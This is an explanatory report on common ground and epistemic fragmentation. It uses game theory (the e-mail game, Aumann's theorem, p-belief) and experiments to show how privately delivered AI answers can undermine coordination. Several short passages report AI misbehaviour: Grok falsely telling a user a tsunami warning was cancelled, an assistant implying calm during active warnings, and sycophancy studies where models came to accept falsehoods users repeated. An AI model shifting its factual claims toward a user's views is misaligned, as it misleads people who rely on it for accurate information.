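# Shared common ground as a goal for AI systems, and how epistemic fragmentation undermines coordination

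## What common ground is and why AI systems bear on it

Common ground is the facts and assumptions that members of a group take for granted and expect one another to take for granted. People rely on it whenever they act together, from arranging a dinner to holding an election. Philosophers and psychologists developed the idea to describe conversations between people. It now bears on artificial intelligence because people increasingly get their facts from AI systems, often while alone. The companies that build those systems also decide, on purpose or by neglect, whether two people who ask the same question get the same facts.

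On 29 July 2025, a magnitude 8.8 earthquake struck off Russia's Kamchatka Peninsula. By 2:43 that afternoon, Hawaiian time, the Pacific Tsunami Warning Center had issued a warning for all of Hawaiʻi, with waves of 3 to 10 feet expected in exposed harbours, according to Businger (2025), an atmospheric scientist at the University of Hawaiʻi. Some people turned to Grok, the chatbot on the social media site X, and got conflicting answers. *US tech companies skewered over false tsunami information* (2025), an article in The Star, reports that one user got the reply that the Center had cancelled the warning at 3:23 p.m. and that Hawaiʻi was safe. Four minutes later, another user got the reply that evacuations were ongoing. The second reply was right, because the warning stayed in force until after 10:30 that night. The article doesn't identify anyone who stayed by the shore because of the wrong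 answer, and the waves did no major damage.

But suppose the two users live next door to each other, and one stays in while the other packs. Each has to guess what the other will do in order to decide whether to fetch the old man at the end of the street, share a car, or drive at all. Standstill traffic clogged major roads on Oʻahu that evening, News From The States reported, so even a well-informed driver's best choice depended on how many others were driving. The neighbours would quickly discover the discrepancy if they talked, but otherwise each will plan around a mistaken idea of what the other has been told.

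### How people build common ground

Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, defined the term for conversations. A proposition φ is common ground in a group if all members accept φ for the purpose of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe that all accept it, and so on. To accept a proposition is to treat it as true for some reason, whether or not one believes it. For example, Alice says at a party that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows that the glass holds Perrier, but he can see whom she means and doesn't correct her. It is now common ground between them that the man is drinking a martini, even though Bob knows he isn't.

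Stalnaker calls a context defective when the participants are wrong about what they jointly accept, and he points out that none of them may notice. In his logic, when a group has a common belief, its members also commonly believe that they have it. But when a group lacks a common belief, its members may not commonly believe that they lack it, because some may mistakenly think that everyone shares the belief. For example, neighbours may sincerely think that the whole street has heard the same news when some of them have not.

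Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, use "grounding" to mean the work people do to reach the state Stalnaker describes. After a speaker presents an utterance, the hearer has to give evidence of understanding, such as a nod, an "uh huh", a fitting reply, or continued attention. The two can stop once both believe that the hearer has understood well enough for the purpose at hand. In one recorded exchange, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. Barbara doesn't quite catch the question and repeats "have a car?", Alan says yeah, and only then does she answer no. On their account, Alan had uttered a question at the start but had not yet succeeded in asking it. Sending a message is therefore not enough to ground it. In an example from Brennan's *The Grounding Problem in Conversations With and Through Computers*, Don has e-mailed Michael about meeting at a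 restaurant and may telephone him if no reply comes.

Grounding therefore benefits the people who take part in it. A user who asks a chatbot about a tsunami warning and has it clarify its answer may end up understanding that answer very well. But the user's neighbour learns nothing from the exchange, and it doesn't tell the user anything about the neighbour.

### Knowing, and knowing that others know

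A group has mutual knowledge of a fact when everyone in it knows the fact. It has common knowledge when everyone also knows that everyone knows it, knows that everyone knows that, and so on. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) gives two cases. In the first, Betty e-mails Fred that she will be in town tomorrow, then sends Barney the same message separately. In the second, she sends one message to both. Fred and Barney learn the same thing either way, but only the joint message lets each count on the other knowing it.

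A puzzle from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Knowledge* (2001) shows why this distinction matters. In its two-person version, two diners both have barbecue sauce on their faces. Each can see the other's face but not her own, so both already know that at least one face is messy. The cook then announces that at least one of them is messy and that he will ring a bell until anyone messy has wiped her face. At the first ring, neither moves. Each diner then reasons: "If my face were clean, she would have seen that, concluded that hers was messy, and wiped it. She didn't, so mine is messy too." At the second ring, both wipe their faces. The cook told them a fact they both knew, but they couldn't have reasoned this way without the announcement, because a diner who supposes her own face is clean would have no reason to think the other knows of any sauce.

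A tsunami siren is a public signal, meaning that everyone receives the information and knows that everyone else does too. An alert that sets off every phone in a café works in roughly the same way.

Philosophers disagree about whether people can hold infinitely many levels of beliefs about each other's beliefs. Some definitions of common ground stop at the third level. Others set no limit, which critics dismiss as psychologically absurd. The dispute changes little for the residents of a street deciding whether to leave, because their trouble starts at the first or second level. It does matter that common ground, unlike knowledge, can be false. For example, Fred and Barney can have it as common ground that Napoleon was Greek.

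Shared facts help most with a coordination problem, a situation in which each person's best choice depends on what they expect the others to do. In the pure case everyone wants the same outcome, as when a couple lose each other in a department store and only need to pick the same spot to meet. Shared facts help less in the case of David Hume's two farmers, whose corn ripens at different times and who each need the other's help with the harvest. The farmer with the later crop reasons that once she has helped her neighbour, he will have nothing to gain by helping her. So she refuses, he refuses in turn, and much of both crops rots. They refuse because each knows what the other stands to gain, not because they lack information.

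Common ground cannot fix the farmers' problem, though an enforceable contract might. Evacuating a street is mostly a coordination problem, with some rivalry over road space, while deciding who pays for a sea wall is mostly a conflict of interests. Public decisions usually involve both coordination and conflicting interests, and it is easy to overestimate what better shared facts would do to resolve the conflicts.

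### Two senses of epistemic fragmentation

The term "epistemic fragmentation" has a narrow meaning and a wider one, and writers switch between them. The narrow meaning, a loss of shared context, comes from *Epistemic fragmentation poses a threat to the governance of online targeting* (Milano, Mittelstadt and colleagues, 2021), a paper about advertising. Readers of a printed newspaper can be certain that other readers see the same advertisements, but readers of its website cannot, because advertisers target each of them separately. The paper uses the term "personal context" for the combination of who a person is and what the platform shows them, which nobody else can see.

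Common ground matters in advertising regulation because regulators have long relied on complaints, and the people who complain are seldom the people at risk. For example, a teacher might see an advertisement that plays on worries about body image, think of her pupils and report it. If the advertisement is targeted at the pupils, each of them sees it alone, and the teacher can't report it because she never sees it.

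Milano and colleagues distinguish epistemic fragmentation from the better-known filter bubble, in which a person meets too few opposing views. Someone could see a wide variety of advertisements and still not know what anyone else sees, so showing each person more variety would not solve the problem. They suggest coarser targeting, quotas on targeted advertisements, an outright ban, and tools that rebuild a public view, such as a paid panel of volunteers whose browsers record what platforms show them. They concede that none of these would be enough alone. Their argument is conceptual, and they do not measure how much harm goes unreported. They expect it to apply to any system that filters and personalises what each user sees, and *Algorithmic profiling as a source of hermeneutical injustice* has since applied the term to individualised predictions in fields such as healthcare and insurance.

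A chatbot's answer fits the definition better than an advertisement does. An advertisement is fixed, so a platform can list it in a public archive, but an answer composed on the spot for one person may exist only in that conversation and the company's records.

In the wider sense, epistemic fragmentation means that groups accept incompatible claims as fact, whether or not they can see that they disagree. Honolulu Civil Beat's *Extreme Weather Is Creating A Perfect Storm Of Misinformation* (2026) describes rumours and conspiracy theories that slow disaster relief and spread too fast for emergency managers to keep up. Incompatible accounts can also arise without AI or rumour. Grist's *Would you trust an emergency alert written by AI?* reports that in 2016 two adjacent California counties announced evacuations for the same wildfire, which one called "voluntary" and the other "mandatory".

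Either kind of fragmentation can occur without the other. Two newspapers that print opposite stories destroy mutual knowledge by dividing people over the facts, but if both are sold on every corner, people can still compare them. If a thousand people each privately receive the same correct answer, they have mutual knowledge but not common knowledge, because they have no way of knowing that they agree. Evidence that people disagree is therefore not evidence that AI systems isolate them, or vice versa.

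### How an AI assistant answers, and why answers differ

An assistant such as ChatGPT, Gemini or Grok runs on a large language model, a program trained on vast quantities of text to predict which words are likely to come next. The model receives the user's question along with instructions from the company that runs the service, the conversation so far, sometimes stored notes about the user, and often text just fetched by a web search. It then builds a reply piece by piece, usually with some randomness. Predicting words this way does not involve checking the reply against a reliable source, as Financial Express' *Why AI still gets things wrong, even when it sounds confident* explains. If the fetched text is current and sound, the reply probably will be too.

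An AI assistant's replies can depend heavily on material the user never sees, so two neighbours using different apps built on the same model could get opposite impressions of the same weather. In *False Reassurance in LLM Severe-Weather Guidance*, Fadurudeen (2026) replayed real US National Weather Service alerts through an assistant based on Anthropic's model Claude. When the assistant received the alerts, none of its replies gave false reassurance. Without them, under a neutral prompt, 26 of 69 replies (37.7%) implied calm while a warning was active. Adding an instruction to disclose that it could not see alerts did not help; 31 of 69 replies implied calm, which was not a statistically significant difference. Access to alerts was not enough either, because under the neutral prompt the assistant raised some alarm in 87.5% of the control cases with no alert, compared with none under the working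 product's prompt. A single rater labelled the alert-case replies, so the exact percentages deserve some caution, but the gaps are very large.

Personalisation means adapting answers to what the system knows or infers about the user. Much of it is harmless or clearly useful. For example, someone in a wheelchair and someone with a van need different evacuation advice, and a system can give it to them without misleading either about whether the warning is in force. The awkward cases are those in which the system decides what to leave out based on who the user is.

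In accommodation, which researchers also call sycophancy, the system's stated position shifts towards the user's views, even on matters of fact. In research that Financial Express describes, GPT-3.5 at first rejected 96 of 100 false statements, then accepted 18 of them after 50 repetitions in the same chat. The seven models tested affirmed repeated falsehoods at rates from about 0.08% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 12.3% for ChatGPT 3.5. Newer models have since replaced both, so these figures illustrate the mechanism but are weak evidence about current systems.

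Nothing in the reporting shows that personalisation or accommodation caused the difference between the two Grok replies in July 2025. Chance, or a bad source that Grok fetched, would be enough to explain it.

### Shared reference or private source

One system with many users could work like the printed newspaper. If everyone who asks about the warning gets the same answer, and everyone expects this, people can plan around that answer. Some AI output is already partly public. Grok replies in open threads on X, and Google often places its AI summaries above other search results. The same system could also work like a separate adviser to each user, giving answers that vary with wording, history and chance, without anyone being able to notice. The underlying model may be the same in both cases, which differ in how consistent its answers are and whether users can tell.

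In KSFR's *Don't let poor AI information lead you astray* (2026), a journalist describes being on a flight that a storm had diverted to Memphis. The man in the next seat asked Gemini whether flights into Dallas–Fort Worth were on hold, and Gemini replied that there was no active ground stop. The journalist had found a Federal Aviation Administration page that listed all flights as halted. When a flight attendant then announced the ground stop over the intercom, the man muttered that this was not the information he was getting. This is only an anecdote, from someone already wary of AI, but it illustrates that a public signal creates common ground only among people who trust its source. Everyone in the cabin heard the announcement and knew that the others had heard it, yet one passenger did not accept it.

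This report examines the goal that AI systems should reliably support common ground. Under this goal, people who ask about the same matter should get the same well-founded facts, whatever their politics, language or setting, and be able to see that others got them too. This is one part of epistemic security, a society's ability to protect the processes that produce and spread reliable information and bring it into decisions. It does not require people to want the same things, so a decision such as whether to build a sea wall will still need a vote.

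Judging progress towards that goal requires asking three separate questions: whether people agree, whether they know that they agree, and whether what they agree on is true. If Grok had publicly posted the false cancellation to every user in Hawaiʻi, they would have agreed and known that they agreed, but they would have been wrong. This is a correlated error, a mistake that many people make at once because they rely on the same source. If each user had instead received the correct warning in a private chat, they would have agreed on the truth, but a family deciding whether to wait for an uncle would still have had to guess what he had heard. A survey can find agreement without showing whether the respondents expected it, and an accuracy test run from one account cannot show what other accounts receive.

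## What formal models say about shared facts and coordination

The philosopher David Lewis put common knowledge at the centre of a theory of social custom in his book *Convention* (1969). He wanted to explain how people settle on practices such as driving on the right, when neither side is better and everyone wants to do what the others do. By his definition, a regularity in a group's behaviour is a convention if everyone conforms to it, everyone expects the others to conform, everyone has roughly the same preferences about the outcomes, and everyone prefers to conform as long as nearly all the others do. There must also be another practice that people would have followed just as willingly if they had expected it of one another. All of this must be common knowledge in the group.

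Without common knowledge, people can make the same choice for reasons that have little to do with convention. A couple who lose each other in a department store might both go to the second floor by luck. Or each might go there believing that the other does so out of habit, when both are trying to guess what the other will do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains that Lewis counted neither case as a convention. He excluded the second because he thought that people who follow a convention must have correct beliefs about one another.

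Lewis explained how an endless series of beliefs about beliefs can follow from a public event, such as a siren, without anyone having to think through the whole series, which nobody could do. Everyone has reason to believe that the siren sounded, and everyone can infer that the others have reason to believe it too and that a wave is coming. If people also know that they share the same "rationality, inductive standards and background information", every further level follows. But any of these conditions can fail. One resident may be deaf, another may suspect that the siren doesn't carry to the far end of the street, and another may think that the authorities sound it for no good reason. The passenger on the flight to Memphis heard the same announcement as the rest of the cabin but drew a different conclusion.

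### Two neighbours and a staircase

Suppose Ana and Ben live on a street that a large wave may flood. An old man who can't manage his stairs lives between them, and carrying him down takes two people. If both go to him, each values the result at 4. A neighbour who stays away packs the car and gets 1, whatever the other does. A neighbour who goes alone can't lift him, loses time, and gets −5.

If Ana thinks that Ben will go with probability p, going is worth 4p − 5(1 − p) = 9p − 5 to her. Staying away is worth 1, so she should go only if p is at least 2/3.

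A siren that Ana and Ben both hear, and know they both hear, makes the rescue possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each expects the other to go, both go and get 4. If each expects the other to stay away, both stay away and get 1, and neither can do better by going alone. The facts about the wave are the same in both cases. A convention helps because if people on the street have always gone for the old man, Ana and Ben each have a reason to expect the other to go.

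If there is no siren and a warden instead phones Ana and Ben separately and tells each of them the truth, they learn as much about the wave as they would have from the siren. But, like Fred and Barney with their separate e-mails, neither knows what the other has heard. Ben won't go unless he got a call, so Ana has to estimate how likely it is that he did. If she puts the chance at 60%, she stays away, and if Ben reasons like her, so does he. Both then load their cars while the old man remains upstairs, even though they know about the danger and would gladly help.

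Making Ana more confident that the warden phoned Ben may not be enough. Suppose she is 90% sure of it, but thinks Ben is only 50% sure that the warden phoned her. She then expects him to stay away, so she stays away too. The rescue fails even if she is wrong about what Ben thinks.

### Rubinstein's electronic mail game

*The Electronic Mail Game* (Rubinstein, 1989) shows that two people who exchange many confirmations to make sure a message was received can still be no better off than if they had never communicated. The example is closely related to an older puzzle about two generals who must attack together but can only communicate through messengers who may not get through.

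Applying his argument to Ana and Ben's payoffs requires a second possible state of the world, in which no wave is coming. Moving a frail man unnecessarily harms him, so in this calm state going has a payoff of −5 whatever the other neighbour does, and staying away still has a payoff of 1. Before any news arrives, danger and calm are equally likely. Only Ana finds out which it is. If there is danger, her computer e-mails Ben, his computer automatically confirms, hers confirms the confirmation, and so on. Each message has a small probability ε of not arriving, and the exchange stops at the first failure.

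With ε = 0.1, the reasoning starts with Ben when he has received nothing. Either the night is calm, or there is danger and Ana's e-mail failed. The probability of danger is ε/(1 + ε), or about 0.09, so he stays away.

Next, suppose Ana knows of the danger and has sent her e-mail but received no confirmation. Her e-mail may have failed, which has probability ε, or it may have arrived and Ben's confirmation failed, which has probability (1 − ε)ε. Given that she has heard nothing, the probability that her own e-mail failed is

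ε / (ε + (1 − ε)ε) = 1/(2 − ε),

which is 0.526. If it failed, Ben has received nothing and stays away. So the chance that he goes is at most 0.474, well short of 2/3, and Ana stays away even though she knows that the wave is coming.

Now suppose Ben has received Ana's e-mail and sent his confirmation, but heard nothing more. By the same calculation, he puts the probability that his confirmation was lost at 0.526. If it was lost, Ana has no confirmation and, by the previous step, stays away. So Ben stays away too. The same argument applies to Ana when she has one confirmation, to Ben when he has two messages, and so on, so neither of them goes, however many messages arrive.

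A more reliable connection does not help. If one message in a thousand fails, about a thousand get through on average before the exchange stops. Whoever is left waiting still thinks it slightly more likely than not that their own last message failed, rather than the reply to it. By then Ana knows that Ben knows that she knows, and so on for hundreds of levels, but both still act as if she had never written.

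Reducing the penalty for going alone does help. If a neighbour who went alone during a real emergency got 0 instead of −5, Ana would need only a 1/4 chance that Ben was coming, so 0.474 would be enough. Both could then go as soon as the first e-mail arrived. The unravelling is a danger for ventures in which people lose a lot when others fail to join.

Rubinstein himself found the result hard to square with how people would behave, and asked whether we wouldn't expect the players to act after 17 messages. Several researchers have blamed the model's assumptions. Binmore and Samuelson found that when sending messages or attending to them takes effort, long chains of confirmation don't arise or people ignore them. The philosopher Harvey Lederman blames the assumption that the players have common knowledge of each other's perfect rationality. Ben should go when Ana's e-mail arrives if he thinks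 it at least two-thirds likely that she is someone who goes as soon as she hears of danger, without working through the regress. Lederman's reply convincingly explains how ordinary people manage to meet for dinner by e-mail, and laboratory tests can check how people really behave. It also means that coordination over an unreliable channel depends on what people believe about each other's character, which strangers have less evidence to judge.

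### High confidence in place of common knowledge

Lederman goes further and doubts that people ever have common knowledge. In his example, Ana and Ben look at a toy sailboat whose mast is 300 centimetres tall, and both can see that it is taller than 100 centimetres. But eyesight is inexact. For all Ana knows, the mast looks 299 centimetres tall to Ben, and if it does, then for all he knows it looks 298 to her. Repeating this step eventually reaches 100, so Lederman argues that they lack common knowledge that the mast is taller than that. Immerman replies that the argument fails if both know that certain heights are impossible, for instance because someone has stolen every mast between 100 and 300 centimetres, and he thinks such gaps are common.

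The dispute matters less in practice than it seems to, because coordination doesn't require certainty at every level. *Approximating common knowledge with common beliefs* (Monderer and Samet, 1989) replaced knowledge with a degree of confidence. *Common p-Belief* (Kajii and Morris, 1997) defines an event as common p-belief when everyone in the group is at least p confident of it, at least p confident that everyone is that confident, and so on at every further level. In Ana and Ben's game, p = 2/3 is high enough. If the danger is common 2/3-belief between them, each can go, expecting the other to go too.

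This explains why the confirmations failed. After a thousand messages, the chain of confident beliefs holds for about a thousand levels and then breaks, because each level depends on somebody having received one more message. So the danger never becomes common 2/3-belief, however long the exchange.

If replies are forbidden, Ana sends one e-mail and gets no answer. When there is danger, she is 90% sure that Ben will read her message, which is more than the 2/3 she needs. When Ben reads it, he knows about the danger and knows that she will go. Both go in 90% of real emergencies. They do much better with less communication because neither has to wait for confirmation. Monderer and Samet proved more generally that people with high enough common p-belief can coordinate even though they have at most one level of mutual knowledge. Clark and Brennan's account of conversation fits this result well,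 because their speakers also stop seeking confirmation once they are confident enough.

Separate phone calls from the warden can also work, provided Ana and Ben know how the warden operates. *Coordination in an email game without "almost common knowledge"* (2003) replaces the one informed player with a mediator who informs both players in the same way. It finds that they can coordinate if messages fail rarely enough, which in the staircase game means at most one time in three. Suppose the warden always phones both neighbours, each call fails independently 10% of the time, and both neighbours know this. Anyone who gets a call is then 90% sure that the other got one too. Both go in 81% of emergencies, and one goes alone in 18%. This is worse than a siren that never fails, but far better than nobody going.

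An AI assistant that many people consult is in much the same position as the warden. If it gives nearly everyone the same warning, only users who know this can infer from their own answers what their neighbours would be told if they asked. Even perfect consistency doesn't help if too few people ask. If Ana thinks there is only an even chance that Ben has consulted the assistant tonight, and he has no other source, she should stay at home.

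Coles and Shorrer found in *Correlation in the Multiplayer Electronic Mail Game* that, in games with several players and channels, messages that fail together are better for coordination than messages that fail independently. Suppose the warden's calls to Ana and Ben each fail 40% of the time. If they fail independently, Ana is only 60% sure that Ben got his call when she gets hers, and nobody ever goes. If both calls depend on a single phone mast that works 60% of the time, Ana knows that Ben got his call whenever she gets hers, and the two can carry the old man down in 60% of emergencies.

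### Larger groups

Coordination among more than two people depends on who is in contact with whom. In a model by the political scientist Michael Chwe, described in the Stanford Encyclopedia, each person will join a risky collective action only if enough others do. People know how many participants each of their contacts requires and whether those contacts are in touch with each other.

Suppose four people, Carla, Dev, Elif and Femi, will each act only if at least three of the four act. They stand in a square, and each is in touch only with the two people next to them, so Carla is in touch with Dev and Femi but not with Elif, who stands opposite her. Each person knows that three people, including themselves, are willing to act, but nobody does. Carla can't rule out that Elif would refuse whatever the others did. If Elif would, then Dev, who isn't in touch with Femi, knows of only one willing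 person besides himself and won't act. Carla therefore can't count on Dev, and the same reasoning stops the other three.

Suppose the group is just as willing as before and still has four connections, but now Carla, Dev and Elif are all in touch with each other and Femi is in touch only with Elif. Carla, Dev and Elif act, and Femi stays at home. Each of the three knows that the other two are willing, knows that they know it, and so on, so they have common knowledge without an announcement.

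In Chwe's model, information spreads across a society faster through loose acquaintances than through close friends. Close friends tend to know one another's friends, so they form tight clusters in which common knowledge arises quickly. These clusters can start an action that needs only a few participants, but the reach of acquaintances matters more when an action needs many. Private conversations with a chatbot create neither kind of tie, so a million people may learn the same fact from one system without learning whether the others are willing to act on it.

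Public meetings solve the coordination problem only if everyone attends the same one. *Faulty Communication* extends Rubinstein's result to groups of more than two who meet publicly, but never all together. A town where each neighbourhood holds its own well-attended meeting can therefore fail to coordinate, as the two e-mailers did.

### Aumann's agreement theorem

So far Ana and Ben have agreed about the danger whenever they had the same news. In 1976 the mathematician Robert Aumann proved that, under strong assumptions, they should end up agreeing even if their news differs. The theorem assumes that they start with the same probabilities for everything that could be the case, called the common prior assumption, and that each then updates on private information by the rules of probability. If it is common knowledge between them that Ana now gives some event probability q and Ben gives it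 probability q′, then q = q′.

The proof starts with all the situations that are still possible given what is common knowledge between Ana and Ben. Whatever information Ana might have received in those situations, her probability for the event is q, so her average probability across them is also q. In the same way, Ben's average is q′. Both averages are for the same event, over the same situations, and Ana and Ben started from the same probabilities, so q and q′ must be equal.

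Common knowledge of the two opinions is essential here, as a standard example shows. Someone draws a ball numbered from 1 to 9 at random, and an alarm sounds if the number is 3 or 4. Ana learns only whether the number is in 1–3, 4–6 or 7–9. Ben learns only whether it is in 1–4, in 5–8, or is 9. The number drawn is 1. Ana knows it is 1, 2 or 3, so she gives the alarm a probability of 1/3. Ben knows it is 1, 2, 3 or 4, so he gives it 1/2. Each can also work out the other's probability, so they have mutual knowledge that they disagree.

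When they share their estimates, Ana says "one third" and Ben says "one half", and neither is surprised. But Ben's statement publicly rules out every number above 4. If the ball were number 4, Ana would now be certain of it, since 4 is the only number left in her middle range. So when she says "still one third", Ben learns that the ball is not number 4 and changes his estimate to one third as well. Geanakoplos and Polemarchakis proved in 1982 that exchanges of this kind always end in agreement.

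Ben learned something from "still one third" only because he knew which ranges Ana could tell apart. Aumann's theorem assumes that each person knows what information the other could have received, though not which piece actually arrived. Epistemic fragmentation in the narrow sense breaks this assumption first. When an AI system composes an answer for one user and other people can't tell what it drew on or left out, they can hear her conclusion without knowing how much evidence supports it.

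Fragmentation in the wider sense threatens the assumption of a common prior. Two groups that have learned over years to trust different sources will read the same news differently, and talking won't bring them to agreement as the theorem describes. They may also stop believing that the other side updates sensibly, which is another belief the theorem depends on.

However, the theorem is a poor baseline for measuring what AI systems have damaged. Milgrom and Stokey derived from it that people who differ only in their information should never make speculative trades with each other, because an offer to bet reveals what the other side knows. People made such bets long before chatbots existed, and they still do. The common prior assumption is also contested even for ideally rational people, because its main defence, that differences of opinion can come only from differences in information, more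 or less restates it.

The theorem still holds approximately when people fall slightly short of common knowledge. Monderer and Samet showed that if two people's probabilities for an event are common p-belief between them, those probabilities differ by at most 2(1 − p). Neeman (1993), in *A Note on Approximating Agreeing to Disagree Results with Common p-Beliefs*, tightened the limit to 1 − p and gave an example that reaches it. At p = 0.9, two people who share a prior can be at most ten percentage points apart. So knowing only part of what others have seen still brings people's opinions closer, as long as they share starting assumptions.

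### What a public signal costs

In the models so far, public information has only helped, but Stephen Morris and Hyun Song Shin's *Social Value of Public Information* (2002) describes a way it can do harm. In their model, many people each choose a number and want it to be close to both an uncertain true value and the numbers others choose. The weight on matching the others is r, between 0 and 1, and the weight on being right is 1 − r. Everyone sees the same public signal and a private signal of their own. A signal's precision is one divided by the variance of its error, and it is α for the public signal and β for each private one.

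Someone who cared only about the truth would give the public signal a weight of α/(α + β). In equilibrium people give it more than that, namely

α / (α + β(1 − r)).

If both signals have precision 1 and r = 0.5, the public signal gets a weight of 2/3 instead of 1/2. Suppose everyone else gave it a weight of 1/2. It would then be a better guide to their choices than any private signal, so Ana would do best to give it 0.625. If everyone did the same, her best weight would rise to about 0.656, and repeating this adjustment brings it to 2/3. Everyone then gives their private signal less weight than its precision warrants because nobody else has seen it.

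The effect on accuracy is modest in this case. The average squared error is 0.56 with the equilibrium weight, compared with 0.5 with the truth-seeking weight and 1 without any public signal. A public signal does real harm only when it is poor and people strongly want to match others. If r = 0.75 and the public signal is only a twentieth as precise as a private one, publishing it raises the average squared error from 1 to 1.25.

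Lars Svensson argued in a 2006 comment that such cases are so rare that the paper supports transparency. A slightly more precise public signal does harm only if r is above one half and the public signal has less than an eighth of the precision of a private one. If the public signal is at least as precise as a private one, people are better off having it, whatever the value of r. That condition seems to hold for a central bank or a tsunami warning centre, which usually knows far more than any individual. It is less likely to hold for a source that people consult on everything, including the state of their own street, where a resident looking out of the window may be many times better informed. Morris and Shin also assumed that matching others brings no benefit to society as a whole, because one person's gain from it is another's loss. But matching is very valuable when, for example, two people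 have to carry a third down a staircase, and this strengthens the case for public signals.

### One source or many advisers

A shared source can also make a group's majority less reliable, even when nobody gives the source too much weight. Suppose 101 advisers each answer a yes-or-no question, each is right 60% of the time, and their mistakes are independent. The majority is then right about 98% of the time, because at least 51 advisers must make separate mistakes for it to be wrong. The Marquis de Condorcet published this principle in 1785. If all 101 instead repeat a single source that is right 60% of the time, the majority is also right 60% of the time, and their unanimous vote is no stronger evidence than one adviser's answer.

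The majority becomes less accurate well before everyone uses the same source. If 11 of the 101 rely on one source and the other 90 remain independent, the majority is right about 91% of the time. With 21 relying on it, the figure falls to about 71%. With 51, it is exactly 60%, because they form a majority and the other 50 votes can't change the result. A source that a fifth of the public relies on can thus cause much of the loss that a universal one would, if the rest are evenly enough divided.

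These figures assume that the shared source is no better than one adviser. A source that is right 98% of the time does as well as the whole independent crowd, and for tsunamis, reading the gauges is clearly better than polling the neighbours. A shared source is dangerous on questions where it is mediocre but looks authoritative. When independent advisers err, they tend to disagree, which hints that something needs checking, but correlated errors give no such hint. Only audits can establish how often different AI systems give the same answers, and the same wrong answers.

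Sharing can also stop people from gathering the evidence that would correct them. The philosopher Kevin Zollman, in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), simulated groups of researchers who choose between an established method and a new one that is slightly better. Each researcher uses whichever method currently looks better to her, observes the results, and passes them on to her contacts. Groups in which everyone was in contact with everyone settled on a method fastest, but they chose the worse one more often than groups in which each researcher had only two contacts.

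An unlucky run of early results explains the difference. In a fully connected group, everyone sees these results at once and abandons the new method, so nobody produces the further results that would have shown its worth. In a sparse network, researchers who haven't seen the early results keep testing. Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017) later found that the effect appears only when the problem is hard, because the group is small, the methods are nearly equal, or each round yields little data. On easier questions, more communication does little harm and saves time. Zollman's result therefore supports protecting some independence among researchers working on hard questions, but it gives little reason to keep neighbors from receiving the same flood warning.

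A group can also have both independence and publicity if they come one after the other. In a secret ballot with a public count, voters judge separately and then all learn the same total. If 101 observers each judged the sea for themselves and a siren announced their majority view, Ana and Ben would have both the crowd's accuracy and the common knowledge that only a public signal gives.

### Agreement without truth

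Suppose that Ana and Ben always hear the siren and expect each other to obey it, and that when it sounds the danger is real with probability s. Going is worth 4s − 5(1 − s), so obeying is worthwhile only if s is at least 2/3. A source that is right 60% of the time isn't worth following here, even if everyone follows it. Limited accuracy and limited reach also compound. If a warning is right 80% of the time and independently reaches the other neighbour 80% of the time, the chance that both the wave and the other neighbour turn up is only 64%. That is below 2/3, so attempting the rescue is again not worthwhile.

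But the siren's accuracy doesn't affect whether Ana and Ben coordinate. On a calm night, a false alarm brings both of them to the old man's door at the same moment. Each has predicted the other correctly, and each gets −5. Lewis later called the term "common knowledge" unfortunate because there is no assurance that what people hold in this way is knowledge, or even that it is true.

When people only need to do the same thing, a shared false belief can coordinate them as well as a true one. If everyone on a street believes that the bridge is closed, they will all take the coast road and travel together, even if the bridge is open. A resident who knows it is open still has a good reason to take the coast road if she wants company, and seeing her there gives her neighbours another reason to think the bridge is closed.

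## Experiments on how people coordinate with and without shared facts

Real people are less easily deterred from coordinating than the players in Rubinstein's e-mail game, but they care a great deal about whether news is public. In *The psychology of coordination and common knowledge*, Thomas, DeScioli and colleagues (2014) paired people as a butcher and a baker. The baker could make dinner rolls for a small but certain profit, or hot dog buns for a larger profit that depended on the butcher making hot dogs. The butcher faced the matching choice. According to Pacific Standard's *Common Knowledge Makes Us More Cooperative*, 1,033 people took part in four experiments.

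The researchers varied how the baker heard that hot dogs were fetching a good price. In one version, a messenger told the baker, who had no idea what the butcher knew. In two others, the baker also learned that the butcher had heard the price, but their knowledge of what the other knew stopped after a step or two. In the last, a loudspeaker announced the price to everyone. Harvard Gazette's *Understanding common knowledge* (2015) quotes Thomas as saying that about 15% of players tried to cooperate with private knowledge, 50% with shared knowledge and 85% with common knowledge. The Association for Psychological Science's *Uncommon Insights Into Common Knowledge* gives about 10%, just under half and about 90%. These are all round numbers, and the differences between the two accounts are small compared with the effect.

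The bakers who stuck to dinner rolls knew the price of hot dogs. They didn't switch to hot dogs because they couldn't tell whether the butcher also knew the price, or whether he was counting on them to switch.

Partly shared knowledge may waste the most effort. Suppose a baker knows that the butcher has heard the price, but the butcher doesn't know that the baker has. The butcher then has only private knowledge, and if he behaves like other players with private knowledge, there is about a 15% chance that he makes hot dogs. About half of the bakers in this position made buns, so roughly 42% of them would have baked buns for a butcher who hadn't made hot dogs. The same calculation gives about 13% after a loudspeaker announcement or when both players have only private knowledge.

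People seem to overestimate how much others know about one another. De Freitas, Huang and Pinker (2026), in *Recursive mentalizing and public salience in the perception of common knowledge*, showed 57 people cartoons of two library guards who see a student spill coffee. In one cartoon the guards can see each other, and in another bookshelves block their view of each other. Participants then judged whether one guard had reason to believe a sentence with 18 layers of "she knows that I'm aware that she realises". When the guards could see each other, 89.5% thought the belief justified. When the shelves hid them, 17.5% still thought so, though neither guard could tell that the other had seen anything. Two of the three researchers made a similar mistake while designing the study, and the third caught it. The experiment tested inferences about cartoon characters rather than coordination, but the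 same error would lead someone who had read a warning alone to expect everyone on their street to have read it.

### Larger groups and a temptation to hold back

In *Common knowledge promotes cooperation in the threshold public goods game*, Deutchman, Amir and colleagues (2022) gave each player in a group of six 30 cents to keep or put into a common pot. If enough players paid in, the researchers doubled the pot and split it equally among all six. If too few did, those who had paid lost their money. Some players learned how many contributors the group needed but couldn't be sure that the others had seen the same instructions. Others learned that everyone had seen the instructions and knew that everyone else had.

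Across two studies with 5,580 people, players were more likely to contribute when they had common knowledge of the threshold. How many others they expected to contribute, and how certain they were, statistically accounted for part of the effect. Deutchman (2023), in *The Role of Mentalizing in Coordinating Cooperative Behavior and Social Norm Cognition*, found that children can use common knowledge in this way by age six.

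The stakes were tiny, and the rules were hard to follow. In the first study, the team recruited 3,365 people and analysed 2,252. They excluded 618 of the others for failing questions about how the game worked. The finding therefore describes people who understood what their partners stood to gain, and people in an emergency may not understand this.

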